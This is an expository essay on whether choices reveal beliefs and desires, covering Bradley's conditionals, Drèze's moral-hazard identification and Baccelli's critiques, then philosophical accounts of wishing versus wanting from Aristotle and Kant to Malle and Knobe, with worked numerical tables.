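Richard Bradley's repair uses only preferences, but in *A representation theorem for a decision theory with conditionals* (1998) he extends them to sentences of the form "if A, then B". Hattiangadi and Stefánsson repeat his example of someone who would rather learn that there will be white wine if dinner is chicken than that there will be beer if dinner is beef. Bradley proves that preferences between conditionals can determine a unique probability function and a desirability function that is unique apart from its scale.

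For example, the picnicker might learn that she will get champagne if it is sunny, or that she will get a lift home if it rains. Suppose champagne would add 0.4 to the desirability of a sunny day, and a lift would add 0.3 to the desirability of a rainy one. If neither piece of news changes how likely she thinks rain is, we can work out how much each improves her prospects by multiplying the added desirability by the probability that she will benefit.

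| | Champagne if sunny | Lift if rainy |
|---|---|---|
| The picnicker | 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.12 | 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.12 |
| Her rival | 0.48 × 0.145 = 0.07 | 0.28 × 0.542 = 0.15 |

The additions differ for the rival because we transformed her desirabilities for "sunny with champagne" and "rainy with a lift" like all the others. The picnicker is indifferent between the two pieces of news, but her rival would rather hear about the lift. Bradley's conditionals can therefore distinguish two people who agree about every proposition in Jeffrey's original theory. In this example, one case of indifference is enough to show that *c* is 0.

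Joyce objects that Bradley's proof assumes too much, because it requires that for any two propositions X and Y, some Z makes "Y and Z" exactly as welcome as X. If X is the asteroid and Y is the thousand years of peace, it is hard to think of a Z bad enough to make "Y and Z" as unwelcome as X.

Hattiangadi and Stefánsson seem to go too far when they argue that no choice could reveal a preference between the conditionals about chicken and beef. A guest who doesn't know what is for dinner could be allowed to leave the kitchen one instruction, either to serve white wine with chicken or to serve beer with beef. A friend could likewise offer the picnicker either the champagne if it is sunny or the lift if it rains. Her choice would reveal something about her beliefs if she thought it had no connection with the weather. A rival could still be indifferent between the offers if she thought the chance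 of sun was 50% given that she chose the champagne and 46% given that she chose the lift. That would be an odd belief about the weather, so here we can reasonably assume that the picnicker doesn't hold it.

Many other conditionals concern things nobody can choose, though, such as whether the pipes have burst if there was a frost last night. Even when a person does face a choice, it may reveal a different desire from the one we want to infer. In an example from Bradley's *Decision Theory with a Human Face* (2015), which Seamus Bradley quotes in his review of the book, a man would prefer to act bravely if a bully confronted him, but predicts that he would then prefer to run. Watching him run would show us what he wanted once the bully was there, but not that he had earlier preferred to act bravely.

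Since *c* is a single number, a few well-chosen offers might be enough to determine it. But we would first need to know how the picnicker ranks ordinary propositions, including how much she prefers sun to rain. We can't learn that directly from her choices, because she can't choose the weather.

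## Does the power to influence events reveal what bets hide?

The picnicker can't choose the weather, but people can often influence the events they care about, as when a patient changes her diet or a driver slows down. Decision theorists usually assume that people have no such influence, because someone who can change the probability of an event may do so in response to the bets we offer her. From 1958 onwards, the Belgian economist Jacques Drèze argued that when people can change probabilities, we can learn things about their beliefs and desires from their choices that we can't learn from bets on events they can't influence. Economists call the ability to change probabilities *moral hazard*, a term from insurance. A homeowner who has insured a house for more than it is worth may become careless with matches, or even burn it down.

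### An archer who may aim to miss

Drèze (1987), in *Espérance morale avec risque moral*, gives the example of an archer in an Olympic contest. The archer doesn't care whether we promise him $100 if he wins, if he loses, or if a coin lands heads. We might conclude that he gives himself an even chance of winning. But if we promised him $100,000 for losing, he might aim to miss.

We can't see where the archer means to aim, but Drèze found a sign of influence in the archer's choices. Suppose the archer cares only about the money, his best effort gives him a 0.5 chance of winning, and a coin toss will decide whether he gets the prize for winning or for losing. We ask whether he would like the toss before or after the contest. If the toss comes first, he can try his best when the prize is for winning and miss on purpose when it is for losing, so his chance of getting the prize is ½ × 0.5 + ½ ×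 1 = 0.75. If the toss comes afterwards, his chance is 0.5 however he aims. He will therefore want the toss first, while someone with no influence wouldn't mind either way.

Anscombe and Aumann assumed that nobody minds when such a toss takes place. Drèze required only that nobody prefers the later toss. He added that the timing shouldn't matter if one of the two bets pays the same whatever happens, because such a bet gives no reason to influence anything. From these conditions and some standard ones, he proved that a person values a bet *f* at

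V(f) = max Σ p(s) × u(f(s))

where the maximum is over a set Π of probability functions. Drèze's interpretation is that Π contains the probabilities she thinks she can bring about. For each bet, she brings about the ones that suit it best. The archer's set contains every probability of winning from 0 to 0.5. If the set contains only one probability function, we are back to ordinary expected utility.

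This version of the theorem assumes that a prize is worth the same in every state. Dreze and Rustichini (2000) drop that assumption in *State-dependent utility and decision theory*. They find that choices identify the whole set if it is *full-dimensional*, and only partly identify it otherwise. With two states, a set is full-dimensional if it contains two different probability functions. With three states, it must contain three, none of which is a mixture of the other two.

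### Why the rival no longer fits

The woman in our earlier example thought two states equally likely and valued £x at x in both. We multiplied her probabilities by 1.6 and 0.4 and divided her utilities by the same numbers to get a rival who made all the same bets. Now suppose the states are that a friend gets a job and that he doesn't, and the woman could raise his chance of getting it from 0.5 to 0.8 by writing a letter. We can try the same multipliers on her probabilities after the letter.

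| | Friend gets the job | Friend doesn't | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **No letter** | | | |
| The woman's probabilities | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Multiplied by 1.6 and 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 1 |
| **Letter** | | | |
| The woman's probabilities | 0.8 | 0.2 | 1 |
| Multiplied by 1.6 and 0.4 | 1.28 | 0.08 | 1.36 |

The numbers in the last row add up to 1.36, so they aren't probabilities. Dividing them by 1.36 would make them probabilities, and would give the rival a probability of about 0.94 that the friend gets the job. But it would also divide the rival's value for every bet by 1.36 if she writes the letter, and leave it unchanged if she doesn't.

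We can detect the difference by offering each of them £100 if the friend gets the job without a letter from her, or £70 if he gets it with one. For the woman, these offers are worth 0.5 × £100 = £50 and 0.8 × £70 = £56, so she writes the letter. For the rival, they are worth £50 and about £41, so she doesn't.

Other multipliers would fail too. To match the woman's choices, the multipliers k₁ and k₂ must have the same average with the letter as without it:

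0.5k₁ + 0.5k₂ = 0.8k₁ + 0.2k₂

This is true only if k₁ = k₂, and then the rival has the same probabilities as the woman. *A Theory of Bayesian Decision Making* (Karni, 2008) states the general condition that a rescaling fails if its average differs between actions. Baccelli, who traces the main idea to Drèze's 1961 article, proves that no rival remains if there are as many linearly independent probability functions as states. His proof assumes that the value of a prize doesn't depend on which bet the person has taken.

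### How much she wants her friend to get the job

Bets on fixed events also can't show how much someone cares which state occurs. Suppose that, apart from any money, the friend's success would be worth 10 to the woman and his failure −10. Without the letter, these average 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 10 = 0, so they make no difference to the value of any bet. With the letter, they average 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 10 = 6. If writing the letter is no trouble, she would pay up to £6 for the chance to write it, while a woman who didn't care about her friend would pay nothing. Dreze and Rustichini conclude more generally that a full-dimensional set identifies the zeros of utility in different states relative to each other, as well as the units.

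We could learn this even without knowing that she can write a letter, by offering her tickets that pay only if her friend doesn't get the job and asking what guaranteed sum she would take instead.

| Ticket pays | Sum if she doesn't care about her friend | Sum if she does |
|---|---|---|
| £10 | £5 | £2 |
| £20 | £10 | £4 |
| £30 | £15 | £9 |

If she doesn't care about her friend, she won't write the letter when she holds a ticket, and each pound on the ticket is worth 50p to her. If she does care, she will write it as long as the ticket pays less than £20, so she has only a 0.2 chance of collecting. Above £20 she would rather not write it, and each extra pound is also worth 50p to her. We can infer from the change at £20 that she would need exactly £20 to make up for his disappointment.

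### The sailor needs a forecast

In 2018 Drèze illustrated the method with a sailor planning to cross from Bermuda to the Azores as a storm builds over the Atlantic. The sailor may cross safely, meet the storm and suffer minor damage, or meet it and lose his mast. He could take on a volunteer crew, which would make him less likely to lose the mast if he meets the storm. We can invent numbers for his beliefs and for those of a rival.

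| | No storm | Storm, minor damage | Storm, mast lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| **The sailor** | | | |
| Alone | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| With a crew | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| **His rival** | | | |
| Alone | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| With a crew | 0.8 | 0.16 | 0.04 |

The rival multiplies the sailor's probability of no storm by 1.6 and his other probabilities by 0.4, and divides the corresponding utilities by the same numbers. The rival's probabilities add up to 1 in both rows, so the rival and the sailor would make the same choices about bets and about the crew. The crew lets us compare what money is worth to the sailor with and without a mast, because it changes the chance of losing the mast in a storm. But no crew can change the chance of a storm, so we still can't tell whether he expects one.

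Drèze's solution is to let the sailor wait for tomorrow's forecast. Suppose the weather office says there is an even chance that the storm will turn west, and that he will certainly cross safely if it does and certainly meet the storm if it doesn't. A rival who accepts these odds can't think that the chance of a safe crossing is 0.8. More generally, we can let the sailor choose his bets after he hears the forecast, and use his choices to compare what money is worth to him with and without a storm. Together with his choices about the crew, this comparison identifies all his probabilities.

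The forecast helps only because the sailor accepts the weather office's odds. Drèze calls this assumption restrictive and says that using the sailor's own odds would be harder. He also admits that people will rarely have enough actions and information for full identification.

### A concert promoter hires an envious agent

The employer in Karni's example was wrong about a worker's beliefs and so offered him a contract with the wrong incentives. *Why Does it Matter that Beliefs and Valuations be Correctly Represented?* (Grant and Karni, 2002) gives a similar example with numbers. A producer hires an agent to advertise a concert that will bring in $200 if demand is high, $100 if it is moderate and $30 if it is low. With a narrow campaign, all three are equally likely. A wide campaign rules out low demand and leaves the other two equally likely, but it lowers the agent's utility by 3 units rather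 than 1. The producer can't see which campaign he runs, so she can base his pay only on demand. She also can't fine him.

She knows exactly how he bets on the level of demand, and assumes that money is worth the same to him whatever that level is. But he envies her. In one version of the example, he values his pay more when she earns less. In the other, he always values his pay the same, but he also enjoys her earning less.

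| | Pay means more when she earns less | He enjoys her earning less |
|---|---|---|
| His utility from pay *w* if demand is high, moderate, low | √w, 1.5√w, 2.5√w | √w, √w + 1, √w + 2 |
| Probabilities she infers | 0.2, 0.3, 0.5 | ⅓, ⅓, ⅓ |
| Pay she offers if demand isn't low | $16 | $36 |
| Profit she expects | $134 | $114 |
| His utility from the wide campaign | 2 | 3.5 |
| His utility from the narrow campaign | 2.33 | 4 |

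In both versions she offers him no pay if demand is low, expecting this to make him choose the wide campaign, but he chooses the narrow one. In the version where his pay means more to him if she earns less, she thinks he sees an even chance of low demand under the narrow campaign, and so of not being paid, but he thinks the chance is one in three. In the other version she is right about his beliefs, but doesn't know that the wide campaign would deprive him of the pleasure of seeing her concert fail.

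Her expected profit is really about $99 in one case and $86 in the other. She would have made $109 by paying him a flat $1 to run the narrow campaign. Grant and Karni conclude that the product of probability and utility is enough to predict someone's bets, but not enough when a contract is meant to change how that person influences the probabilities.

### Influence within Savage's framework

Many decision theorists have thought that Savage's framework can't handle people who influence events. Joyce, for example, wrote in 1999 that it makes sense only if the probabilities of the states don't depend on what the person chooses. In *Moral Hazard, the Savage Framework, and State-Dependent Utility* (2019), Baccelli disagrees, at least when the aim is to describe someone's bets.

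His main example is a manager who can decide whether her employee is promoted. In this adaptation, a coin that she can't influence also affects what she wins.

| Bet | Heads, promoted | Heads, not promoted | Tails, promoted | Tails, not promoted | Best average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | £50 | £0 | £40 | £30 | £45, by promoting |
| B | £0 | £50 | £40 | £30 | £40, by not promoting |
| C | £50 | £0 | £10 | £100 | £50, by not promoting |
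| D | £0 | £50 | £10 | £100 | £75, by not promoting |

She has to decide on the promotion before the coin lands. Bets A and B pay the same as each other if the coin lands tails, and so do C and D. If it lands heads, C pays the same as A, and D the same as B. Savage's second axiom requires her to prefer C to D if she prefers A to B, but she prefers A to B and D to C. She violates the axiom even though she maximises expected utility, because changing the payments for tails changes what she will do about the promotion.

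Baccelli shows that we can still describe her bets using only Savage's acts if we give up his second axiom and adapt axioms that Shiri Alon and David Schmeidler published in 2014. Their axioms describe a cautious person who is unsure which of several probability functions is right and judges each bet by its worst expected utility. Baccelli reverses the axiom that expresses this caution, so the new axioms describe someone who judges each bet by its best expected utility, as in Drèze's formula.

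But the manager's bets also fit an optimist who has no influence over promotions, isn't sure how likely they are, and always assumes the most favourable probability. In his other 2019 paper, Baccelli makes the same point about Drèze's own model, so preferring an early coin toss doesn't prove that someone has influence either. We may be able to infer from the manager's bets which probabilities she considers, but we need to know something else about her to say whether she thinks she can choose among them.

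### A coach who influences every result

Baccelli also concludes that influence is generally not enough to identify beliefs. Dreze and Rustichini had described their condition as requiring the agent to believe that she can influence the probability of every state. Baccelli gives a counterexample with three states, which we can imagine as the possible results of a football match. A coach can make a draw more likely by playing defensively, but she thinks her team is as likely to win as to lose whatever tactics she chooses.

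| | Win | Draw | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| **The coach** | | | |
| Attacking | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Defensive | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| **Her rival** | | | |
| Attacking | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Defensive | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| **Utility of £x to the rival** | 2u(x) | u(x) | ⅔u(x) |

If £x is worth u(x) to the coach whatever the result, she and the rival value every bet the same under either kind of tactics. For example, if the team attacks, a prize of £x for winning is worth 0.4 × u(x) to the coach and 0.2 × 2u(x) to the rival, which are equal. Although the coach can change the probability of every result, her choices don't show whether she thinks a win is as likely as a loss or only a third as likely.

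The example doesn't refute the theorem, because the coach's set isn't full-dimensional. Any other tactics that kept wins and losses equally likely would only give her another mixture of the same two rows. She would need a way to change the chance of winning relative to losing, such as training harder. Baccelli objects to the claim that influence over every state is enough, and he is right. Seeing which tactics she chose wouldn't help either, since the rival would choose the same ones.

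### When influence has a price

So far we have assumed that writing the letter takes the woman no time or effort. Without that assumption, if she would give up £4 to write it, she may care about her friend and find that helping him is worth £6 to her, less £2 for her time and effort. But she may instead not care whether he gets the job and just enjoy writing letters. Drèze's 2018 model has the same ambiguity. It allows actions to have a positive or negative value of their own, but this leaves the zeros of utility in the different states undetermined.

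Hidden costs can also make beliefs look inconsistent. In another of Baccelli's examples, the manager can give her employee's promotion any probability she chooses, but this costs her 20 units of utility times that probability. The prizes are also in units of utility.

| Prizes | Bet on the promotion | Bet on an event with a fixed probability of ½ |
|---|---|---|
| 100 if she wins, 0 if not | 100 − 20 = 80 | 50 |
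| 50 if she wins, 40 if not | 40, by not promoting | 45 |

The manager bets on the promotion when the stakes are high and on the other event when they are low. The farmer who became more careful with money after a bad harvest showed the same pattern. An observer who doesn't know about the manager's effort could therefore mistake its burden for a change in what prizes are worth to her.

Karni separates the cost from the concern by looking for a bet that leaves the person equally well off in every state. For the woman, this is the £20 ticket, which makes up for her friend's disappointment. While she holds it, she has no reason to influence the result, so whatever she would still pay to write the letter, or to avoid writing it, must be due to the writing itself. To find such bets, Karni checks whether news about the states changes how a person weighs one action against another. The news shouldn't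 change this if she is equally well off in every state.

This method works only if we can see the actions and such a bet exists. Drèze doubts that one exists in some important cases, such as life insurance and dangerous jobs, because perhaps no payment to a man's heirs would make dying as good for him as living. He suggests looking instead for pairs of bets where switching from one to the other adds the same utility in every state. If the probabilities vary enough, we can then work out what an extra pound is worth to the man in each state, though not how much he wants to live.

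### What the action itself may change

The argument against the rival also assumed that writing the letter wouldn't change what money was worth to her. If writing it made every prize worth 1.36 times as much, this would cancel the division by 1.36, and she would again make all the same choices as the woman. If utility can depend on both the state and the act, we can construct rivals separately for each act, and nothing limits them. Baccelli points out in *Expected Utility in 3D* (2018) that letting utility depend on acts adds infinitely many explanations, even for choices that fit ordinary expected utility.

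Baccelli doesn't think this kind of utility has any clear interpretation, but insists that anyone who excludes it should say so. It seems strange that a letter would make all money worth 36% more, but something similar is quite plausible in the sailor's case. If he takes on volunteers and loses the mast, he may need money more urgently because he has to get them home. Drèze's model excludes this possibility, and he says he has not found a way to allow it.

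### Beliefs about what one can do

Even full identification may not give us the belief we wanted. If Mr Smith were to perform his wife's operation himself, his choices might reveal how likely he thinks she is to survive under each method he could use, but Mrs Smith might want to know her chances with a different surgeon. Baccelli's philosophical objection to Drèze's approach is that every probability in the set describes what will happen given something the person does. These probabilities therefore mix the person's beliefs about the world with their beliefs about their own abilities.

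This matters less if we can see the actions and one of them is to do nothing. The woman's probability of 0.5 without the letter is what an observer would want to know about her friend's chances. If the letter is hidden, we may learn only that she considers probabilities from 0.5 to 0.8, not which of them applies if she does nothing. Baccelli also presses the objection hardest when the actions are hidden.

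Drèze and Rustichini accepted that their approach is no use for states entirely outside a person's control, such as the weather. We could find out how much the woman wants her friend to get the job by asking what she would give up to help him. But the picnicker can do nothing to bring about sun, and some philosophers would say that, strictly speaking, she only wishes for it rather than wants it.

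## What distinguishes a desire from a mere wish?

If wanting something means being ready to act for it, perhaps the picnicker doesn't want sun, and someone who studies only her actions isn't missing any of her desires. But if she does want it, people have desires that may never show in their actions. Philosophers have distinguished wishing from other kinds of wanting since ancient Greece, though they have defined the distinction in different ways.

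### Aristotle on wishing and choosing

In the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle contrasts wish with choice. People can wish for something impossible, such as immortality, or for something that depends on others, such as a particular athlete winning a competition. But they can choose only what they think they could bring about by their own efforts, and anyone who claimed to choose the impossible would seem silly.

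For Aristotle, choice results from deliberation. We start from an end and work backwards through the means until we reach something we could do now. We give up if a step turns out to be impossible, as when we need money and can't get it, but we try if it seems possible. He counts what our friends could do for us as possible, because the effort still begins with us. But no Spartan deliberates about the best constitution for the Scythians, because he can't change a foreign people's laws.

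Aristotle also allows that some wishes lead to action. He says that we wish to be healthy and choose the acts that will make us healthy. The same kind of attitude can therefore lead to action or not, depending on what a person thinks she can do. Suppose a spectator wishes for a runner to win and then realises that he could lend the runner better shoes. He may now choose to lend them, though his wish is no stronger than before.

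In *Wanting and Its Symptoms*, Roughley points out a puzzle in the athlete example. Aristotle regards wishing as a form of striving, but it is hard to see how anyone could strive for a result they can't influence. Kant faced a similar puzzle in the eighteenth century.

### Kant's idle wishes

Kant defined the faculty of desire as the power to cause things by having ideas of them. For example, someone thinks of a cup of tea, and the thought leads her to make one. In 1788 August Wilhelm Rehberg, reviewing one of Kant's books, objected that this definition leaves out wishes. A wish is a kind of desire, but people often wish for things they can't bring about.

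*Dutifully Wishing* (Englert, 2017) describes how Kant changed his view of wishes. In a draft from about 1789, he treated them as failures of the faculty of desire and thought a definition of that faculty could ignore them, much as logicians ignore the effects of prejudice on reasoning. He blamed novels for encouraging wishes and thought morality should warn against them because they waste our energy. In the version he published in 1793, he dropped the warning and argued that wishes fit his definition after all. His examples include wanting to undo the past and wanting to skip the wait for a longed-for moment. He thought that even in these cases, a person's idea of the thing pushes her towards producing it, although she knows she will fail. As evidence, he mentioned longing, and prayers to avert disasters that seem unavoidable.

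Englert concludes that Kant came to see wishing as something that makes people strive for ends they can't reach alone but might reach with help. He relies partly on the 1793 version, where Kant wrote that nobody could produce the object of a wish by means of the wish "alone". This is weak evidence that help might be enough, since Kant still included undoing the past among his examples and still wrote that the person can expect no success. But the claim about striving matters to an observer because, if Kant was right about prayer, even hopeless wishes influence what people do, so their actions may reveal the wishes.

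Kant also suggested why people wish for things they know they can't get. We usually discover what we can do by trying, so if we never tried until we were sure of success, we would leave much of our power unused.

In *General Introduction to the Metaphysic of Morals* (1797), Kant held that a person chooses something she desires if she is conscious that her action has the power to produce it, and otherwise only wishes for it. Suppose two women who would both like it to rain perform the same rain dance, one because she is sure that it works and the other to entertain her neighbours. If mistaken confidence counts, the first woman is choosing rain and the second is only wishing for it, but nobody could tell this from the dance.

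### Trying to get

In her 1957 book *Intention*, the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe wrote that "the primitive sign of wanting is trying to get". Gosling notes in *Desirability Characterisations* that Anscombe was concerned only with wants that lead to action or explain it, and set aside "fruitless yearnings". On that reading, her remark doesn't imply that the picnicker doesn't want sun just because she isn't trying to get it.

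Even when we know what someone is trying to get, we may not know what he wants it for. Anscombe thought that if we keep asking him, his answers must end in something he regards as desirable. Gosling tests this idea with a man who is shopping for lobster because he enjoys his food. A friend tells him that lobster is bad for him, and he doesn't care. The friend then convinces him that only healthy food is enjoyable, so he chooses a nut cutlet instead and explains that it is healthy. Anyone who took this as his final answer would think him a hypochondriac, but he still wants pleasure as much as before and has only changed his belief about which food will give it to him.

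People also want things that they aren't trying to get. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009) gives the example of Janet, who craves a yellow mango when she has none at home and isn't willing to go shopping. We can still say that she has a disposition to get one, as a sugar lump has a disposition to dissolve even while it is dry. This suggests that to desire something is to be disposed to act so as to bring it about. But a woman with a stutter is disposed to act so as to stutter, and she doesn't want to. The usual definition therefore mentions belief:

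To desire that p is to be disposed to do what would bring about p if one's beliefs were true.

The woman's stuttering isn't caused by a belief that it will get her something, so it no longer counts as a desire. Hunter's *Lacking, Needing, and Wanting* names Robert Stalnaker and Michael Smith among the philosophers who take wanting to be a disposition to behave in certain ways. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, this general approach is the most widely held theory of desire.

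The philosopher Dennis Stampe objected that the definition still covers too much. A nervous tennis player may believe that if he serves in a certain way, he will double-fault and lose the point. That thought may then make him serve that way. He has done what he believed would cause a double fault, but he didn't want one. An observer who knew the player's belief and saw the serve would wrongly infer that he wanted to double-fault.

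Some philosophers avoid this problem by defining desires as states whose biological function is to produce action. A belief about double faults sometimes produces them, but that isn't its function. This seems a good reply to Stampe, but it makes the observer's task harder. Besides knowing what the player believed, she would have to know whether a belief or a desire led to the serve, and either can lead to the same serve.

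### Why an observer needs the beliefs first

Suppose a football fan is watching his team on television, far from the stadium, and deciding whether to wear his team scarf. The table shows what we would expect under the dispositional definition.

| | Thinks the scarf is lucky | Thinks it is unlucky | Thinks it makes no difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Wants his team to win** | Wears it | Takes it off | Either |
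| **Wants his team to lose** | Takes it off | Wears it | Either |

A fan who has bet against his team and thinks the scarf is unlucky will put it on, and so will a loyal fan who thinks it is lucky. As with the umbrella, we can't infer the desire from the action without knowing the belief.

One could define belief in the same style, so that to believe something is to be disposed to act in ways that would satisfy one's desires if it were true. We would then need to know the fan's desires before we could identify his beliefs. Both definitions may be correct accounts of what belief and desire are, and together they rule out many combinations of the two, but they don't give an observer a place to start.

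The last column of the table matters most for wishes. Most fans know that nothing they do at home will affect the match, so they have no reason to do anything for their team's sake. Yet they seem to want the team to win as much as the superstitious fans do.

### The past, pi and the Weather Watchers

In other cases, even a superstitious person could not act on what they want. The Stanford Encyclopedia, citing the philosopher Timothy Schroeder, gives the example of someone who wants pi to be a rational number, meaning a ratio of two whole numbers. Others may want never to have been born, or want a committee to decide in their favour regardless of what they do.

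If we apply the definition literally, it doesn't distinguish a person who longs for pi to be rational from a person who doesn't care. Nobody believes that any action would make pi rational, so we could say that everyone is trivially ready to do all the things they believe would make it rational, or that nobody is ready to do any such thing.

One reply, which the Stanford Encyclopedia credits to Wall, is that these people still have dispositions to act, even if reasonable people are unlikely ever to act on them. On this view, we should ask what they would do if they believed they could succeed. This works well for the football fan. He would shout at the television if he came to believe it helped, and we can imagine him believing this without changing much else about him. It also works fairly well for a woman who regrets a quarrel and would press a button if she thought it would undo what she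 said.

The reply is less convincing for pi. A person would have to be badly confused about mathematics to believe that pressing a button could make pi rational, and what she would do in that state may tell us little about what she wants now. The committee case is harder still, because the woman wants a decision that doesn't depend on anything she does. If she bribed the members, their decision would depend on the bribe. She can't coherently believe that anything she does would bring about what she wants, so it doesn't help to ask what she would do if she believed this.

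In 1994, Galen Strawson imagined the Weather Watchers, creatures who care about the weather but cannot act at all. We can suppose that sunshine delights them and rain disappoints them. Strawson argued that creatures who can feel pleasure and displeasure but cannot act would still seem to want the things that would please them. He thought the same might be true of some real people who have lost their dispositions to act through neurological injury.

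A Weather Watcher who believed that shouting would bring out the sun still couldn't shout. We could ask what it would do if it also had a voice or a body, but then we would be imagining a very different creature. A defender of the dispositional theory might answer that the new creature would act to bring sun because the old one wanted sun. That may well be true, but it uses the desire to explain the disposition, when the theory says that the desire is the disposition.

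Some philosophers rely on the link between desire and action without claiming that it holds for every possible creature. In *Getting what you want*, Grant and Phillips-Brown (2019) assume that agents are disposed to satisfy their desires, but allow that this may not apply to the Weather Watchers. An observer of ordinary people likewise needs to assume only that people usually act on their desires when they think they can. She doesn't need to decide whether desire consists in this.

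### What the other replies cost

A philosopher who wants to keep the dispositional definition can say that the fan, the picnicker and the Weather Watchers have wishes rather than desires. Ordinary English doesn't support this distinction very well. Roughley cites the psychologists Karen Bartsch and Henry Wellman, who found that the young children in their sample used "want" in 97% of their references to desires. The children used it even for things they thought they couldn't get. But a philosopher can give "desire" a narrower meaning than children give "want", so this is a minor objection.

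The larger problem is that a wish could become a desire without any change in how much the person cares. Take the woman who could help her friend get a job by writing a letter. Before it occurred to her that a letter might help, she could only wish for his success. Once it did, she was disposed to write, and so had a desire. But she may have cared about the same result throughout, for the same reasons and just as strongly, and changed only her belief about what she could do. It seems simpler to say that she wanted him to get the job all along, and that a mere wish of this kind is a desire together with the belief that one can do nothing to satisfy it.

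Pleasure-based theories instead define desire by feeling. To want something is to be disposed to feel pleasure when it seems true and displeasure when it seems false. On this view, the picnicker and the Weather Watchers want sun in the same sense, and someone could want pi to be rational. But philosophers including Wayne Davis and Schroeder argue that pleasure normally results from satisfying desires. If they are right, a desire can't be the pleasure itself, because a cause is different from its effect.

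A pleasure-based theory also makes actions less direct evidence of what someone wants. If desires only happen to move people to act, an observer has to assume that the person being observed, like most people, pursues what she enjoys. Carolyn Morillo connected pleasure to action more closely, arguing that pleasure is the release of dopamine by the brain's reward system and that this release also leads to action. But the Stanford Encyclopedia describes evidence against this view. Rats without their reward systems still seem to enjoy tastes, and some drugs produce pleasure without acting on that system.

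Schroeder instead defines desire in terms of learning. He agrees with Morillo that the reward system is the common cause of the usual effects of desire, but he thinks pleasure is only one of these effects. In his theory, to want something is to use representations of it to drive reward-based learning. Suppose that whenever a boy sees his mother smile, his brain strengthens the habits that led up to the smile. On this theory, he wants her to smile, even if he is doing nothing about it now. An observer might learn about his desires by watching which of his habits grow stronger, but would learn less from a single action.

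Schroeder's theory doesn't require a disposition to act, so it can allow for people who want things they could never bring about. The drawback is that a creature that could neither move nor feel could still have desires, as long as it could represent things and learn from rewards. The Stanford Encyclopedia also notes that nobody acquires the idea of desire by hearing about reward-based learning. Schroeder can reply that people had the idea of water long before they knew its chemistry. But then the theory depends on what neuroscientists discover, and evidence that action and pleasure have different causes would count against it.

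Other philosophers say that wanting something is believing that it is good, or having it appear good. This view also allows for wishes about the past or the weather. But rats want to get away from cats, and they don't seem to represent anything as good.

Hunter thinks that wanting requires neither a mind nor a connection with action. He says that to want something is to lack something one needs, so a dry geranium wants water and a rusty gear wants oil. He expects the objection that people want things they don't need, such as another scoop of ice cream, and replies that everybody needs a little joy at times. If he is right, we could find out what people want by studying their needs, and people could be mistaken about their own wants. He has some sympathy with the suggestion that he is describing only one of several meanings of "want". That seems likely, since someone might long for pi to be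 rational, but it is hard to see why anyone would need it to be.

All of these theories have problems, but the Weather Watchers and the letter writer both count against the view that wanting is just being ready to act. The letter writer's case is stronger because it doesn't depend on an imaginary creature. People often learn that they can do something about a situation they already cared about.

### How people tell desires from intentions

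In *The Distinction between Desire and Intention*, Malle and Knobe (2001) studied how people classify one another's states of mind, not what those states really are. They treated "want", "wish" and "hope" as verbs of desire, and "intend", "plan" and "decide" as verbs of intention. They proposed that people look for three signs of an intention: that it concerns the person's own action, that it results from reasoning, and that the person is committed to it.

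They first looked at about 400 uses of these verbs in a news database. Intentions referred to the person who held them in 98% of cases, and desires did in 63%. Two raters, who could not see the verb, also judged how much the person could control what was intended or desired, on a scale from −2 to +2. The average was −0.28 for "wish" and 0.24 for "want", compared with 0.94 for "plan" and 1.46 for "decide".

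In two further studies, with 109 and 206 students, they left a blank in each sentence and asked the students to choose the best verb. The table shows how often the students chose a verb of intention for some of the sentences.

| What the sentence describes | Chose a verb of intention |
|---|---|
| **Whose action it is** | |
| A speaker insists that someone else be back by midnight | 6% |
| A speaker insists that she herself will be back by midnight | 82% |
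| **Place in her reasoning** | |
| Beth considers buying risky shares but fears losing money | 30% |
| Beth needs money fast, and so turns to risky shares | 89% |
| **Commitment** | |
| A woman may move to Europe some day, her childhood dream | 15% |
| She may move to Europe next year | 41% |
| She may move to Europe and has already given notice | 84% |

The differences are large and in the direction Malle and Knobe predicted. But the studies measure which word sounds right in a sentence, which may not match how people judge a friend whose behaviour they can see. Malle and Knobe also warn against reading much into the small minorities, because the students answered these questions in a 40-minute set of questionnaires that didn't hold everyone's attention.

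The experiments can't show how people distinguish wanting from wishing, because "wish" was not among the verbs the students could choose. In the news database, people had less control over the things they wished for than over the things they wanted, which hints at a difference. But this gap was smaller than the gap between "want" and any verb of intention, and Malle and Knobe don't report testing it. The distinction they found is closer to Aristotle's distinction between wish and choice than to one between wish and desire.

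Malle and Knobe also discuss how belief affects these judgments. Suppose a woman decides to start her car without knowing that the alternator has failed. An onlooker who knows about the fault will still say that she intends to start it. If she knows about the fault and thinks she can't start the car, he will say only that she wishes to. The two cases differ only in what she believes, since the car is equally broken in both. Malle and Knobe offer this as a plausible judgment and didn't test it, but it fits what Aristotle and Kant said about choice.

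### What we can infer when someone does nothing

On Malle and Knobe's account, a person who has a desire to do something considers whether she is able to do it, and whether other desires outweigh this one, before she forms an intention. If a woman stays home on Saturday instead of climbing a mountain, she may not want to climb it. But she may also think she couldn't reach the top, or there may be something else she would rather do.

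We can quantify this using the example of the letter to help a friend. The benefit of writing is how much more the woman would like her friend to succeed than to fail, multiplied by how much she thinks the letter would raise his chances. She writes if this benefit is greater than the value she places on the time and effort. The table describes three women who don't write.

| | Success rather than failure | Rise in his chances, as she sees it | Benefit of writing | Time and effort | Benefit minus cost |
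|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Doesn't care about him** | 0 | 0.3 | 0 | 2 | −2 |
| **Thinks a letter is useless** | 20 | 0 | 0 | 2 | −2 |
| **Has something better to do** | 20 | 0.3 | 6 | 8 | −2 |

All three women are equally unwilling to write, and an observer who saw only that no letter arrived couldn't tell them apart. Only the first has no desire for her friend to succeed. The other two have that desire, but the second lacks a belief and the third has a stronger competing desire. The second woman's desire might be mistaken for a mere wish, as might the third's if she always had something better to do.

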